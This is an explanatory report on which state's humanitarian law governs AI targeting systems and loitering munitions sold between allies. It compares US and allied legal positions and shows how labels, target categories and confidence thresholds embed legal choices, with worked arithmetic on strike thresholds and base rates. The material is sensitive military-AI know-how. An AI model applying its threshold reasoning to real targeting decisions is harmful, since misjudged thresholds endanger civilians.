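# Whose Legal and Ethical Rules an AI System Follows When Allied Nations Use It

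## Rules of war, rules of engagement and the software that applies them

Armed forces use software to find, sort and attack targets, and many buy that software, or weapons that carry it, from an ally. The company that builds the system (the supplier) must follow the laws and export rules of its own country (the seller). The state that acquires and uses the system (the buyer) may have joined other treaties, may interpret the shared ones differently and may give its soldiers stricter orders. International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to an armed conflict use force. Under IHL, the buyer must meet its own obligations, but the system reflects choices that engineers in another country made earlier, often with another customer's legal advice in mind.

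No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts adopted a set of elements for possible future rules, as its chair reported at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The conference met in November and gave states two years to develop rules. Around 100 countries wanted binding ones, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the conference did not decide whether the rules would be binding. For now, a buyer has to rely on general rules that states wrote for all kinds of attack.

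### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

A US Department of Defense directive, summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The weapon's sensors and software determine which object it strikes and when. The definition includes weapons whose attacks an operator can watch and call off. The directive classes "fire and forget" missiles separately, as semi-autonomous, because an operator has already selected their targets.

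The definition does not depend on artificial intelligence. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object that it covers missile interceptors and even landmines. The UN expert group nonetheless settled on similar wording, limited to systems that can engage a target in a way that results in loss of life. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the group's last day, the chair explained that the test is what a system can do, regardless of its designers' purpose. A weapon still counts as autonomous if people fix a category of targets beforehand and the weapon then determines which members to attack. If staff pick out one enemy formation and send the weapon against it, they have chosen the target themselves.

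A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or actions for a person to decide on. It might scan drone video and give an officer a list of suspected gun positions, and the officer then studies the images and decides whether to order a strike. The officer picks the particular target, whereas no person does so once an autonomous weapon system has been launched. The same image-recognition model could serve in both, and the practical difference shrinks if the officer has ten seconds per entry and no other source of information. The legal difference remains because the officer can finish every required check before anyone fires.

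*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reports that autonomous weapon systems are already in use, mostly against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and often under human supervision. The ICRC, which has a mandate to promote this body of law, also warns of a trend towards looser limits on where, and against what, forces may use these weapons.

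### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Three rules are central to targeting. They appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that contains most of the written rules on targeting in wars between states. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) explains that the three rules are also part of customary law, which binds states that never joined the treaty.

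Distinction (Article 48) obliges the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and combatants gain protection once they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Unlike a tank, which qualifies by its nature, a bus qualifies only through its use. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and returns to civilian service before the strike, so that its legal status changes although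 it looks the same throughout.

Even an attack on a lawful target is unlawful under the rule of proportionality (Article 51(5)(b)) if the attacker may expect it to cause incidental harm to civilians or civilian objects that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Compliance depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, not on the actual outcome. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, and the treaty gives no formula for weighing them. A risk to two bystanders might be acceptable in an attack on a headquarters but excessive in an attack on a single lorry.

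Precautions (Article 57) are the steps an attacker must take to make the other two rules effective. Anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, refrain from a disproportionate attack, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, divides verification into four tasks in Articles of War's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). The attacker gathers information, assesses its reliability, characterises the target in law, and confirms that the object about to be hit is the one that was characterised. Sari calls the last task individuation. It is separate from legal characterisation because a lawyer can establish that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without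 knowing whether a particular shape on a sensor is a launcher or a civilian van.

### Orders, caveats and ethical limits

Soldiers usually work from rules of engagement (ROE), a state's orders to its forces on when, where and against whom they may use force, rather than directly from the treaties. ROE cannot make an unlawful attack lawful, but they are often stricter than the law. For example, international humanitarian law may permit an attack on a fuel depot that the ROE allow only with a general's approval.

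In a multinational operation, a state may add a national caveat, which limits what its own forces may do. *International humanitarian law interoperability in multinational operations* (Zwanenburg, 2014) quotes NATO's definition, which covers any national restriction that keeps NATO commanders from using a force "fully in line with the approved operation plan". A caveat may concern where troops can go or which of the operation's rules of engagement they will follow. When a state declines a particular mission on such grounds, officers say it is playing the "red card".

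The same restriction can come from law, policy or ethics, with different consequences. For example, IHL currently does not ban all use of autonomous weapons against people. The ICRC wants states to adopt such a ban, partly for ethical reasons, and describes it as an addition to existing law. If a buyer writes the ban into its ROE, it becomes policy. The buyer's soldiers must obey it or face discipline, but the government can drop it next month, and a breach does not by itself violate IHL. If states put the ban in a treaty, it becomes law for those that join, which may not include the seller. The US directive also separates these layers, listing the law of war, treaties, weapon safety rules and ROE as distinct standards for using a weapon and referring elsewhere to the department's ethical principles for AI.

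The Martens Clause, which Additional Protocol I repeats from older treaties, is one disputed way for ethics to enter the law. It keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers their case. Human Rights Watch argues that weapons without sufficient human control violate both. Critics reply that a weapon without emotions may strike more precisely and so spare more civilians, and that public opinion is divided. Boulanin and colleagues report disagreement even on whether the clause is a source of law or only moral guidance. A buyer with ethical objections is safer putting them in its orders than relying on the clause.

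### Whom the law binds

International humanitarian law (IHL) places duties on states and people. A state must respect IHL and ensure respect for it, and is responsible for what its armed forces do. If they break the law, the state must stop the violation and make full reparation. Individuals can be criminally liable for war crimes, and commanders can also be liable for failing to control their subordinates. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, covers only natural persons, so no court applying it can convict a machine. In 2019 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted a guiding principle that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

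The user's law therefore applies whatever the software does. If a buyer's forces launch a weapon, the attack is the buyer's act and the buyer's obligations govern it. A default setting that was lawful in the seller's country is no defence. Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, relied on the same principle in September 2026 to avoid taking on duties it had never accepted. Its delegate put on record, in the United Nations transcript, that the expert group's text applies to each state only to the extent of that state's own obligations. By the same principle, a state that has accepted those duties keeps all of them when it buys from a country with fewer.

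States disagree about how much of the judging a person must do. Some hold that a weapon may apply a legal test if engineers can express the test in terms that sensors and software handle reliably. Others hold that the three rules require human judgement in context, however good the technology becomes.

The ICRC takes a position close to the second. According to Sari's Articles of War piece, it wants users to satisfy themselves, when they activate a weapon, that every strike it might make will be lawful across the whole area and period of its operation. Sari counters that verification concerns a specific object, and at activation there is no specific object yet. For example, a crew can launch the Harpy, a munition from the Israeli company IAI, into an area without knowing where any radar is. The Harpy circles, compares the radar emissions it detects with a stored library of hostile signatures,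 dives on a match, and breaks off if the radar goes silent. People have already classed active hostile radars as military objectives, assembled the library and set how good a match must be, but the weapon picks out the specific radar to attack.

This account of how such weapons work is hard to fault. It is less reassuring about their use near civilians, because Sari accepts that proportionality judgements are widely thought to be beyond current systems. The weapon would then have to return control to a person, which slows it down, or abandon the attack whenever civilians or their property might be harmed, which makes it much less useful. On either view, people do most of their share of the legal work before launch, and some of them work for the supplier.

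### Where a rule can sit in a system

A system's targeting logic consists of the target categories, thresholds, defaults and priorities by which it classifies things and proposes or makes attacks. Legal and ethical choices can enter that logic, or surround it, in several places:

- Training labels are the tags that people put on example images, and whoever tags a pickup truck as a "military vehicle" has drawn part of the line between military and civilian.
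- Target categories list what the system can treat as open to attack, such as "radar" or "armoured vehicle".
- Confidence thresholds set how strong a match must be before the system proposes or makes an attack, and so how much doubt someone has agreed to tolerate.
- Fixed prohibitions are blocks that the user cannot lift, for instance on engaging anything the software recognises as an ambulance.
- Mission settings are the limits a user enters before a launch, such as the search area, the time allowed or, on Rafael's SPICE-250 guided bomb, the policy for engaging secondary targets.
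- The operator's screen affects what a person can check and how quickly, which is why the US directive requires an interface that trained operators readily understand.
- The supplier's terms of use may forbid, by contract, something that the buyer's law permits.

### A munition from state A in the hands of state B

Suppose a company in state A designs a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area, finds a target and dives on it, and state B buys it. State A is not a party to Additional Protocol I. Within NATO, only the United States and Turkey are in that position, according to Articles of War's *The United States and (Most of) the Rest* (2024). State B is a party to both the Protocol and the European Convention on Human Rights, which the court in Strasbourg enforces. The Protocol obliges B to carry out an Article 36 review, which checks whether B could lawfully use a new weapon.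 Human rights law matters most if B uses the munition in policing or other security work, where force must be absolutely necessary and a last resort. The ICRC thinks that autonomous weapons designed to attack people would probably fail that standard.

The munition carries a camera and an image-recognition model. The company collected and labelled the training images, defined the target categories and set the default confidence threshold. B's soldiers enter the search area and flight time, and select the categories they want.

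Suppose that twenty minutes after launch the camera picks up a lorry beside a farm building, and the model scores it 0.84 out of 1 for "military truck". The munition dives if the threshold is 0.80 but keeps circling if it is 0.90. Nobody in B has looked at this lorry. B's commander ordered the launch, B's treaties define a lawful target and B will be responsible for the strike, but an engineer in A chose the labels and the threshold. It is therefore unclear whose judgement decides what counts as a target.

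## Comparing the seller's legal position with the buyer's

State B cannot tell whether the lorry beside the farm building is a proper target until it knows where its own law differs from state A's. Its lawyers can learn most of this from public documents before anyone signs a contract. They begin with the treaties each state has joined and any reservations it made, because a reservation can cancel a duty in the treaty's text. They then compare the two states' military manuals to see how each interprets the rules that both accept. They list weapons directives, ethical principles for AI and orders on the use of force separately, because a minister can often change these at short notice. Each entry needs a date and a note of the targets it affects, since a disagreement over prisoners of war, for example, matters little for a munition that only attacks vehicles.

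The differences between the United States and its allies are the best documented. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, set them out in an October 2024 primer for Articles of War's *Lieber Papers Series*. The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the Ottawa Treaty on anti-personnel mines, the Convention on Cluster Munitions or the Rome Statute. It accepts many of the Protocol's rules as customary law but interprets some of them more permissively than its allies do. Schmitt attributes both its absence from these treaties and its more permissive interpretations to the weight the country gives to military necessity. He also warns that states can change their legal positions "rather precipitously", and some of the positions he described have already changed.

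Many of the American positions come from the Department of Defense's Law of War Manual, first issued in 2015, which is authoritative guidance for the department's personnel. Caroline Krass, then the department's General Counsel, noted in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* that the manual does not necessarily reflect the views of the whole US government. A buyer can use it as evidence of how American forces and their suppliers understand the law, but not as a promise.

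### Objects that finance a war

Both sides use the Protocol's definition of a military objective, which the United States accepts as customary law. They agree that it covers a tank, a flat from which enemy officers command troops and a weapons factory. The United States also includes "war-sustaining" objects, those without which the enemy could not keep its war effort going, even if no fighter ever uses them. Schmitt mentions the Islamic State group's oil sales and the Taliban's income from drugs. On the mainstream view, such revenue is too remotely linked to the fighting to count as an effective contribution to military action, and destroying its source will seldom bring a definite military advantage. The United States replies that sparing the enemy's finances can prolong a war and so lead to more civilian deaths.

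The Manual gives power stations and oil refining and distribution facilities as examples of economic objects that qualify. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, adds that the Manual's passages on civilian participation are loose enough to cover some of the people who work there, which would make those workers targets. Two members of Congress complained about this, but the department did not change the wording when it revised the Manual in 2023. A buyer who finds a category called "fuel infrastructure" in American software should therefore ask whether it means fuel the enemy's forces use or fuel the enemy sells.

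### People who help the fighting

In 2009 the ICRC published guidance on when civilians take a direct part in hostilities and so lose their protection. The United States rejects several of its conclusions.

One dispute is over which acts count as direct participation in hostilities. Schmitt reports that the American test covers combat and any other act that does a lot to help the enemy fight or keep fighting. A man who assembles roadside bombs in the area of operations meets that test but fails the ICRC's narrower one, because the harm comes only when somebody else plants and detonates the bomb.

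The two sides also disagree about how long the loss of protection lasts. Under the ICRC's guidance, it lasts only as long as each specific act, so a farmer who plants bombs at night and works his fields by day regains protection every morning. The United States calls this a "revolving door" and treats a person who repeatedly commits such acts as a participant between them as well.

The widest disagreement is over when members of an armed group may be attacked. The ICRC holds that only members with a "continuous combat function", meaning a lasting role in fighting, may be attacked at any time. Denmark's military manual takes the same view. The United States holds that any member of a hostile armed group may be attacked at any time, whatever their role in it. Schmitt reports an American concern that the ICRC's reading is unfair because it protects an armed group's cook, while the enemy may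 attack a US Army cook at any time.

This matters for software that ranks people, because phone contacts and shared addresses may show that someone associates with a group but reveal much less about the person's job in it. A model that an American supplier built to find members could work as designed and still produce a list that a Danish officer cannot lawfully use without further intelligence on each person on it.

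### Doubt about civilian status

Under Article 50(1) of the Protocol, a party that doubts whether a person is a civilian must consider that person a civilian. Article 52(3) covers objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. In case of doubt, a party must presume that the enemy is not using them for military action.

Until 2023 the Manual rejected any such presumption under customary law. The department argued that the presumption would demand more certainty than war allows and would encourage fighters to hide among civilians. The Manual did rule out attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations". On 31 July 2023 the department reversed its position. American commanders must now presume that persons and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. A new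 section gives examples of ways to verify a target, such as observing it from a surveillance aircraft or reviewing an old target list when new information arrives.

Voss doubts that the change will matter much in practice. Both texts seem to require the same evidence for an attack, although a commander who starts by presuming protection may be more sceptical of weak evidence than one who starts with no presumption. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, who also teach law at West Point, object in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that the department went further than the Protocol's own parties. The American presumption applies from the start and to everything, whereas the Protocol's rules apply only once there is doubt. Article 52(3) also excludes objects that are not normally devoted solely to civilian purposes, which Nasu and Watts say include means of transport and communications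 facilities.

Several allies have narrowed the rule further. The United Kingdom applies it only when there is "substantial doubt". Norway weighs the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking, and Denmark's manual describes cases in which its forces do not apply the presumption. A British buyer of an American system may therefore have a more permissive stated position on this point than the seller.

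Neither text specifies how much doubt is acceptable. Under the Manual, commanders consider the time and resources they have, the risk to civilians if they are wrong, the risk to their own forces and the advantage they expect from the attack. Voss concludes that nobody can set the acceptable level of doubt before an operation or express it as a number. A confidence threshold of 0.80 conflicts with that conclusion because it is a number set in advance.

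### Dams, reprisals and prohibited weapons

With very limited exceptions, Article 56 of the Protocol forbids attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations that could release water or radiation and cause severe civilian losses, even if the installation is a military objective. The United States opposes the rule and relies on distinction and proportionality instead. In its view, there could be good reasons to breach a dam, such as cutting off power to military users or stopping the enemy from releasing the water first. A buyer can record this difference more easily than most others because dams and reactors don't move, so its staff can list them by coordinates. Article 56 doesn't cover gas-fired and coal-fired power stations, so both sides judge them under the general rules.

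A reprisal is an act that would normally break the law of war but that a state commits to make its enemy stop breaking it. The Protocol bans reprisals against civilians, civilian objects, cultural sites, the natural environment and several other things. The United States rejects a blanket ban but requires that other means be exhausted first, that the decision be made at national level and that it be announced publicly. The United Kingdom joined the Protocol with a declaration that keeps a similar option open, after a formal warning and a decision at the highest level of government. Its position on reprisals is closer to that of the United States than to that of many other parties to the Protocol. A weapon's settings should not cover reprisals, because both governments keep that decision for themselves.

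Positions on mines and cluster munitions have changed fastest. Members of the Ottawa Treaty may not use, acquire or transfer anti-personnel mines. When Schmitt wrote, the United States had a policy of not using them outside the Korean Peninsula, so its practice differed little from that of the treaty's members. The United States also limited its use of cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over an area, to types that leave no more than one per cent of the bomblets unexploded. By March 2026 the Defense Department had rolled back its restrictions on mines and gone ahead with buying cluster munitions, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

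Some allies have moved in the same direction because of the threat from Russia. Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025. Later that year Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the Ottawa Treaty. A comparison that a Finnish or Polish ministry made in October 2024 would now be wrong about both the seller and the ministry's own country.

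For a buyer that remains in both treaties, the difference affects targeting software as well as weapons, because the software may recommend a weapon for each target. In American doctrine, cluster munitions are valuable against dispersed troops and artillery batteries, so a program that follows that doctrine could rank one first. Incendiary weapons raise the same problem. The United States has reserved the right to use them against military objectives among civilians if it judges that other weapons would do more harm, a right some of its partners have not reserved.

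The seller and buyer may also differ on what counts as collateral damage, and an estimate may not show this. Some states treat all of the natural environment as a civilian object, except for parts that become military objectives. The United States does not, and generally leaves damage such as small shell craters out of its proportionality assessments. If the software's estimate leaves out damage to woodland, a buyer that counts such damage has to add it by hand.

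### Human rights law abroad

The European Convention on Human Rights binds European allies on some operations abroad. The European Court of Human Rights has applied it outside a state's territory where that state has effective control over an area or a person, even during armed conflict. The United States takes a narrow view of its human rights duties abroad and gives priority to the law of war where the two overlap.

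The clearest effects so far have been on detention. The court requires due process, including review by a judge, for people a European state detains in a conflict. The United States regards such detention as a preventive measure governed almost entirely by the Geneva Conventions and customary law. Schmitt reports that some partners have had to keep detainees in their own facilities because they could not lawfully hand them over to American forces. A program that proposes people for capture is therefore open to a challenge in Europe that its American users may never face. A judge in Strasbourg could ask why soldiers seized a particular man, and a score of 0.9 from the program, without reasons, would probably not be an adequate answer.

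### Policies on human involvement

Beyond the law, states have different policies on how far people must control a weapon. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term that varies with the weapon and the situation. The Congressional Research Service explains that this requirement concerns decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not mean manual control of it. The directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons, but most of them need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this in urgent cases.

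Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is, so a buyer should rely on the text of the directive. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive contains no such rule, and the phrase usually describes semi-autonomous weapons, whose targets a person has selected.

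The directive gives foreign customers little assurance. For exports, it refers to existing technology security and disclosure procedures, so a system's approval for American forces does not show that anyone considered the buyer's law. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, including most decision-support software. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system.

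The directive's current text may not last, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, which gave the Pentagon until 3 September. Public reporting up to early December contains no sign of a new version. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department has meanwhile set deadlines for the new command, which is to begin operating by October 2027. The defence secretary must tell Congress about any change to the directive within 30 days of making it, so congressional committees may hear of a new text before foreign customers do.

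Views differ on how much the revision matters. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he was not especially concerned, because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, questioned whether the 90-day deadline left time for proper analysis. He also asked whether adversaries might exploit accidents with autonomous weapons to undermine American access and basing abroad, which depend on allies' consent. A Senate committee has proposed putting the phrase about human judgement into statute. Its draft would also require systems to record the data and logic behind each target selection (Arms Control Today, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Those records would be useful to a buyer if the seller agreed to share them.

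Allied policies are worded differently from the American one. The United Kingdom's 2022 policy on defence AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Japan has told the CCW that it does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate without human involvement. Both positions sound stricter than the American one, but neither settles whether there is enough human involvement when a munition selects a lorry to attack twenty minutes after launch. British officials will soon have to answer such questions with American colleagues. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the two countries announced a partnership on AI and autonomy in September 2026, partly to make their forces more interoperable.

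Allies' ethical principles are much more alike than their legal positions. The Pentagon's five principles require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, which includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO adopted six in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. This similarity helps allies write common test standards but not agree on targets, because a system could satisfy both lists and still attack the oil truck under one state's law while sparing it under another's.

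### American statements on restraint

Rules of engagement are harder to compare because states keep most of them secret, but public statements give some indication of their direction. On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised "no stupid rules of engagement". Human Rights Watch connected the remark with earlier decisions, including replacing the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolishing teams that worked to limit civilian harm. On 13 March Hegseth promised "no quarter" for the enemy. Taken literally, that means refusing to accept surrender, which the law of war forbids. Some lawmakers and legal experts asked whether he was in effect calling for war crimes. In April President Trump threatened to attack Iranian bridges and power plants.

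Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region as head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), took a different tone in a memo to his forces on 26 May. According to Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026), he required them to distinguish between fighters and civilians at every level, from the campaign plan to individual tactical decisions. He called respect for the law "the source of our legitimacy" and a reason partners stand with the United States. A CENTCOM spokesman described the memo as a general reminder.

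None of this changed a treaty or the Manual, so the legal part of the buyer's list stays the same. The policy part should include a warning that if a supplier sets its defaults to suit American orders, those defaults may loosen or tighten when a minister or commander is replaced. A software update could then apply the change to customers abroad.

### Four targets under two positions

The table compares the two legal positions in a conflict with an armed group. A holds the American positions. B is a party to the Protocol and follows the ICRC's readings. The Protocol covers wars between states, so here B would rely on similar rules of customary law, which are less settled on the question of doubt. Every attack must also satisfy the rules on proportionality and precautions.

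| Target | A's position | B's position | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil truck whose cargo funds the group | Lawful target, as a war-sustaining object | Not a target because of the revenue alone; a target if the fuel is for the group's own vehicles | Who will use the fuel |
| Man who makes roadside bombs at home | Lawful target, including between bombs | Still a civilian, unless he also fights for the group; his workshop is a target, but his death counts as civilian harm | Whether he does more than make bombs |
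| Off-duty member of the group | Lawful target because he is a member | Lawful target if his lasting role is to fight; not if he is the cook | His role in the group |
| Unidentified van | Protected until information indicates a military use | People inside count as civilians in case of doubt; the van may have no presumption of its own | What is known about the van and its passengers |

The bomb-maker example shows that two states can sometimes justify the same strike on different legal grounds. Both may bomb the workshop, but A leaves the man out of its count of civilian harm, while B counts him along with his family and neighbours. With two children in the next room, that one extra death could tip B towards judging the harm excessive. A damage estimate that uses A's categories would give B's officer a figure that is one too low.

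A camera cannot show the fact that decides the cases of the truck and the off-duty member. A truck that supplies the group's pickups looks the same as one that takes oil to market. Even if image recognition identified the truck perfectly, A and B would still disagree about it.

### Managing the gaps without a lawyer at the strike

Schmitt considers the situation "more manageable than it may seem at first glance". Because the United States accepts much of the Protocol as customary law, the two sides reach the same answer on most targets. NATO has long experience with the remaining cases. Legal advisers meet to compare positions, commanders divide tasks so that no state has to break its own rules, and an ally can refuse a task by playing the "red card".

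These remedies work only if someone who knows both positions sees the target in time. That can still happen with decision-support software. B's legal adviser can remove the oil truck from a list that A's logic produced, if the entry explains why the truck is there and the adviser has time to read it. If the entry only reads "logistics vehicle, 0.91", the adviser has no reason to object.

Human review can also fail when the law is not in dispute. In the war with Iran, a US strike hit a school. Cole and Wilkinson cite allegations that the strike relied on outdated data, and reports that an algorithm identified the target and human oversight missed the error. The laws of A and B both protect schools, so even a perfect comparison of them would not have prevented that strike.

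Once an autonomous weapon has been launched, nobody can use the red card to stop an attack on a single lorry. B can still deal with some differences beforehand by excluding dams by location, refusing to buy prohibited munitions and leaving decisions on reprisals to ministers. A munition that attacks only hostile air-defence radars also causes little difficulty, because A and B both class such radars as military objectives. Schmitt's confidence is justified in those cases, but not on questions of revenue, participation and membership, where the answer depends on facts that the weapon cannot sense and nobody is there to supply. For those, B would have to exclude whole categories of target, such as lorries and people, and so forgo some attacks that its law permits.

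The list has to include differences where the seller's rules are stricter than the buyer's, as well as those where they are looser. American policy on doubt may be stricter than a British buyer's, and Lithuania, now outside the cluster munitions treaty, could lawfully use bomblets with a higher failure rate than the American limit that Schmitt described. B breaks no law by accepting a seller's stricter limit, but its commanders may make plans that depend on an attack the system will not carry out, so they need to know about the limit before an operation.

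A buyer also cannot rely on another ally's list. Schmitt notes that the other allies differ among themselves, and that the United States is usually in the minority but seldom alone. Germany's manual, for instance, forbids the use of irritants such as tear gas to fight an adversary in armed conflict, while the United States allows it in some defensive situations. Denmark and the United Kingdom both belong to the Protocol, but the United Kingdom applies its rule on doubt only to substantial doubt. A supplier that offered one "American" and one "allied" configuration would therefore still get the law wrong for some allied customers.

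## Finding the legal choices built into the targeting software

State B now has a dated list of differences between its law and state A's, and it has to find where the product reflects each one. The sales brochure won't help much, because engineers don't write legal positions such as "war-sustaining objects are lawful targets" into a program. The American position on revenue is more likely to appear as a target category, a folder of labelled photographs or a default number, and the people who chose these may not have realised they were making legal choices.

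In *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, proposes a three-step process for designing decision-support systems around the law. Lawyers and programmers first identify the rules that apply to an operation, then build and train the software around facts that matter under those rules. Military lawyers then interpret the software's predictions in light of the law and advise the commander. Deeks doesn't expect programmers to turn the law itself into code. A buyer can reverse this process, working back from what the software does to the legal position behind it.

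### Categories, features and labels

The Lieber Institute's *Will Autonomy in U.S. Military Operations Centralize Legal Decision-making?* (2020), also by Deeks, uses detention as an example. In a war between states, a party may intern only those civilians who pose an imperative threat to security. Software could use features such as hostile acts, age, tribal relationships, past detentions, previous jobs and communications networks to predict how dangerous each internee is. Someone has to decide that each feature is relevant to the legal test.

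The developers would then train the software on past cases, which would build in more legal judgments than the list of features does. If American forces had detained people for belonging to a hostile group, the software would learn to treat signs of membership as signs of danger. An officer from a state that rejects the American view of membership could not tell this from the feature list, which might look reasonable.

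For image recognition, B should first ask for the full list of categories, including any for "unknown" or "none of these". A model with only the categories "tank", "military truck" and "civilian car" may have to divide its score among those three. A cattle lorry could then be labelled a military truck because that is the closest category.

B should next ask who labelled the training images and what instructions they had. If staff were instructed to mark every vehicle in a military convoy as military, the model may learn to identify a family car stuck behind the convoy as a target. The labelling guide also has to specify how to label a pickup with a machine gun on the back, a pickup full of men with rifles, and an empty pickup parked beside the other two. B's lawyer will learn more from those instructions than from a statement that the labels are 99% accurate, because accuracy here means only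 that staff followed the guide.

When labellers disagree about an image, the company can go with the majority, ask a senior colleague or discard the image. Discarding these images makes the data cleaner, but the rule on doubt is about such cases, and this leaves few examples of them in the training data. If an American company wrote the guide before July 2023, it may also reflect the Defense Department's earlier rejection of a presumption of civilian status.

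### The score that permits an attack

The munition from state A dives on a lorry if the model's score reaches the threshold. Simple arithmetic shows what a threshold implies. Let p be the probability that the target is military, B the value of a correct strike and C the cost of a wrong one. An attack gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is pB − (1 − p)C. If holding fire neither gains nor loses anything, attacking is the better choice when

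p > C/(B + C).

If a wrong strike is four times as bad as a correct strike is good, C = 4B and the threshold is 4/5, or 0.80. If it is nineteen times as bad, C = 19B and the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. Conversely, a threshold t implies that C is t/(1 − t) times B, so the munition's alternative setting of 0.90 implies that a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a correct one is good. The lorry scored 0.84, so it is a target for someone who thinks the ratio of C to B is four but not for someone who thinks it is nine.

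International humanitarian law contains no such ratio or threshold, so if the munition arrives with 0.80 as its default, someone chose that number. An engineer may have picked it because it gave the best results in a trial, without thinking about B and C, but the effect on the lorry is the same.

No state should use the formula as its legal test, because it trades civilian lives against military value, and the principle of distinction forbids directing an attack at civilians however great the advantage. But setting any threshold below 1 means accepting that some attacks will hit the wrong target, and B's officials need some way to see how much error they are accepting.

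A single fixed threshold also assumes that B and C are the same for every target, but a wrong strike on an empty van does far less harm than one on a full bus. Holding fire can also cause losses. If M is the loss from letting a real target go, the condition becomes p > C/(B + C + M). With C = 4B and M = 11B, the threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.25. A crew that believes a missile is heading towards it has a very large M and may reasonably fire on weak evidence, but the same threshold would be hard to defend for a munition that searches for lorries.

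A high confidence threshold favours restraint when the system proposes targets, but it can also hide civilians. Deeks's *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict* (Lieber Institute, 2022) suggests showing users only recommendations in which the system has high confidence. If the supplier applies the same threshold to people near the target, a child whom the model scores at 0.6 for "person" will not appear on the officer's screen. B should ask for separate thresholds for finding targets and for finding civilians.

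### The same software in another theatre

The formula requires the probability that a target is military, which a detector's published accuracy does not give. Suppose a detector flags 95% of military vehicles and mistakenly flags 2% of civilian ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 vehicles in two places.

| | 60% of vehicles are military | 5% of vehicles are military |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 6,000 | 500 |
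| Military vehicles flagged | 5,700 | 475 |
| Civilian vehicles | 4,000 | 9,500 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 80 | 190 |
| Share of flagged vehicles that are military | 98.6% | 71.4% |

The first column could describe a front line that most civilians have left, and the second a town well behind it. The detector has the same error rates in both places, but about one flagged vehicle in 72 is civilian on the front line, compared with two in seven in the town. Attacking every flagged vehicle would meet even the 0.95 standard on the front line but miss the 0.80 standard in the town.

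B can work out what share of the traffic must be military vehicles for the detector to meet each standard. The share is at least 8% for the 0.80 standard and about 29% for 0.95. Even though the code is the same, B is in effect buying a different weapon if A's army tested the munition on a front line and B wants to use it along a populated border.

A confidence score can mislead in the same way. Suppose A's company used test images, half of which showed military vehicles, to adjust its model so that 84% of the objects scoring 0.84 were military. If only 5% of the vehicles in B's area are military, and the vehicles there look much like those in the test, a lorry shown on screen with a score of 0.84 has roughly a 22% chance of being military.

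The detection and false-alarm rates may also change when B uses the system, because they depend on the weather, the local vehicles and the enemy. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* gives an example in which the enemy put tyres on its tanks, the sensors no longer recognised them as military objectives, and the developers had to update the software. B's enemy may use tricks that A's engineers have never seen. B therefore needs rates measured in conditions like its own, from enough examples to be reliable.

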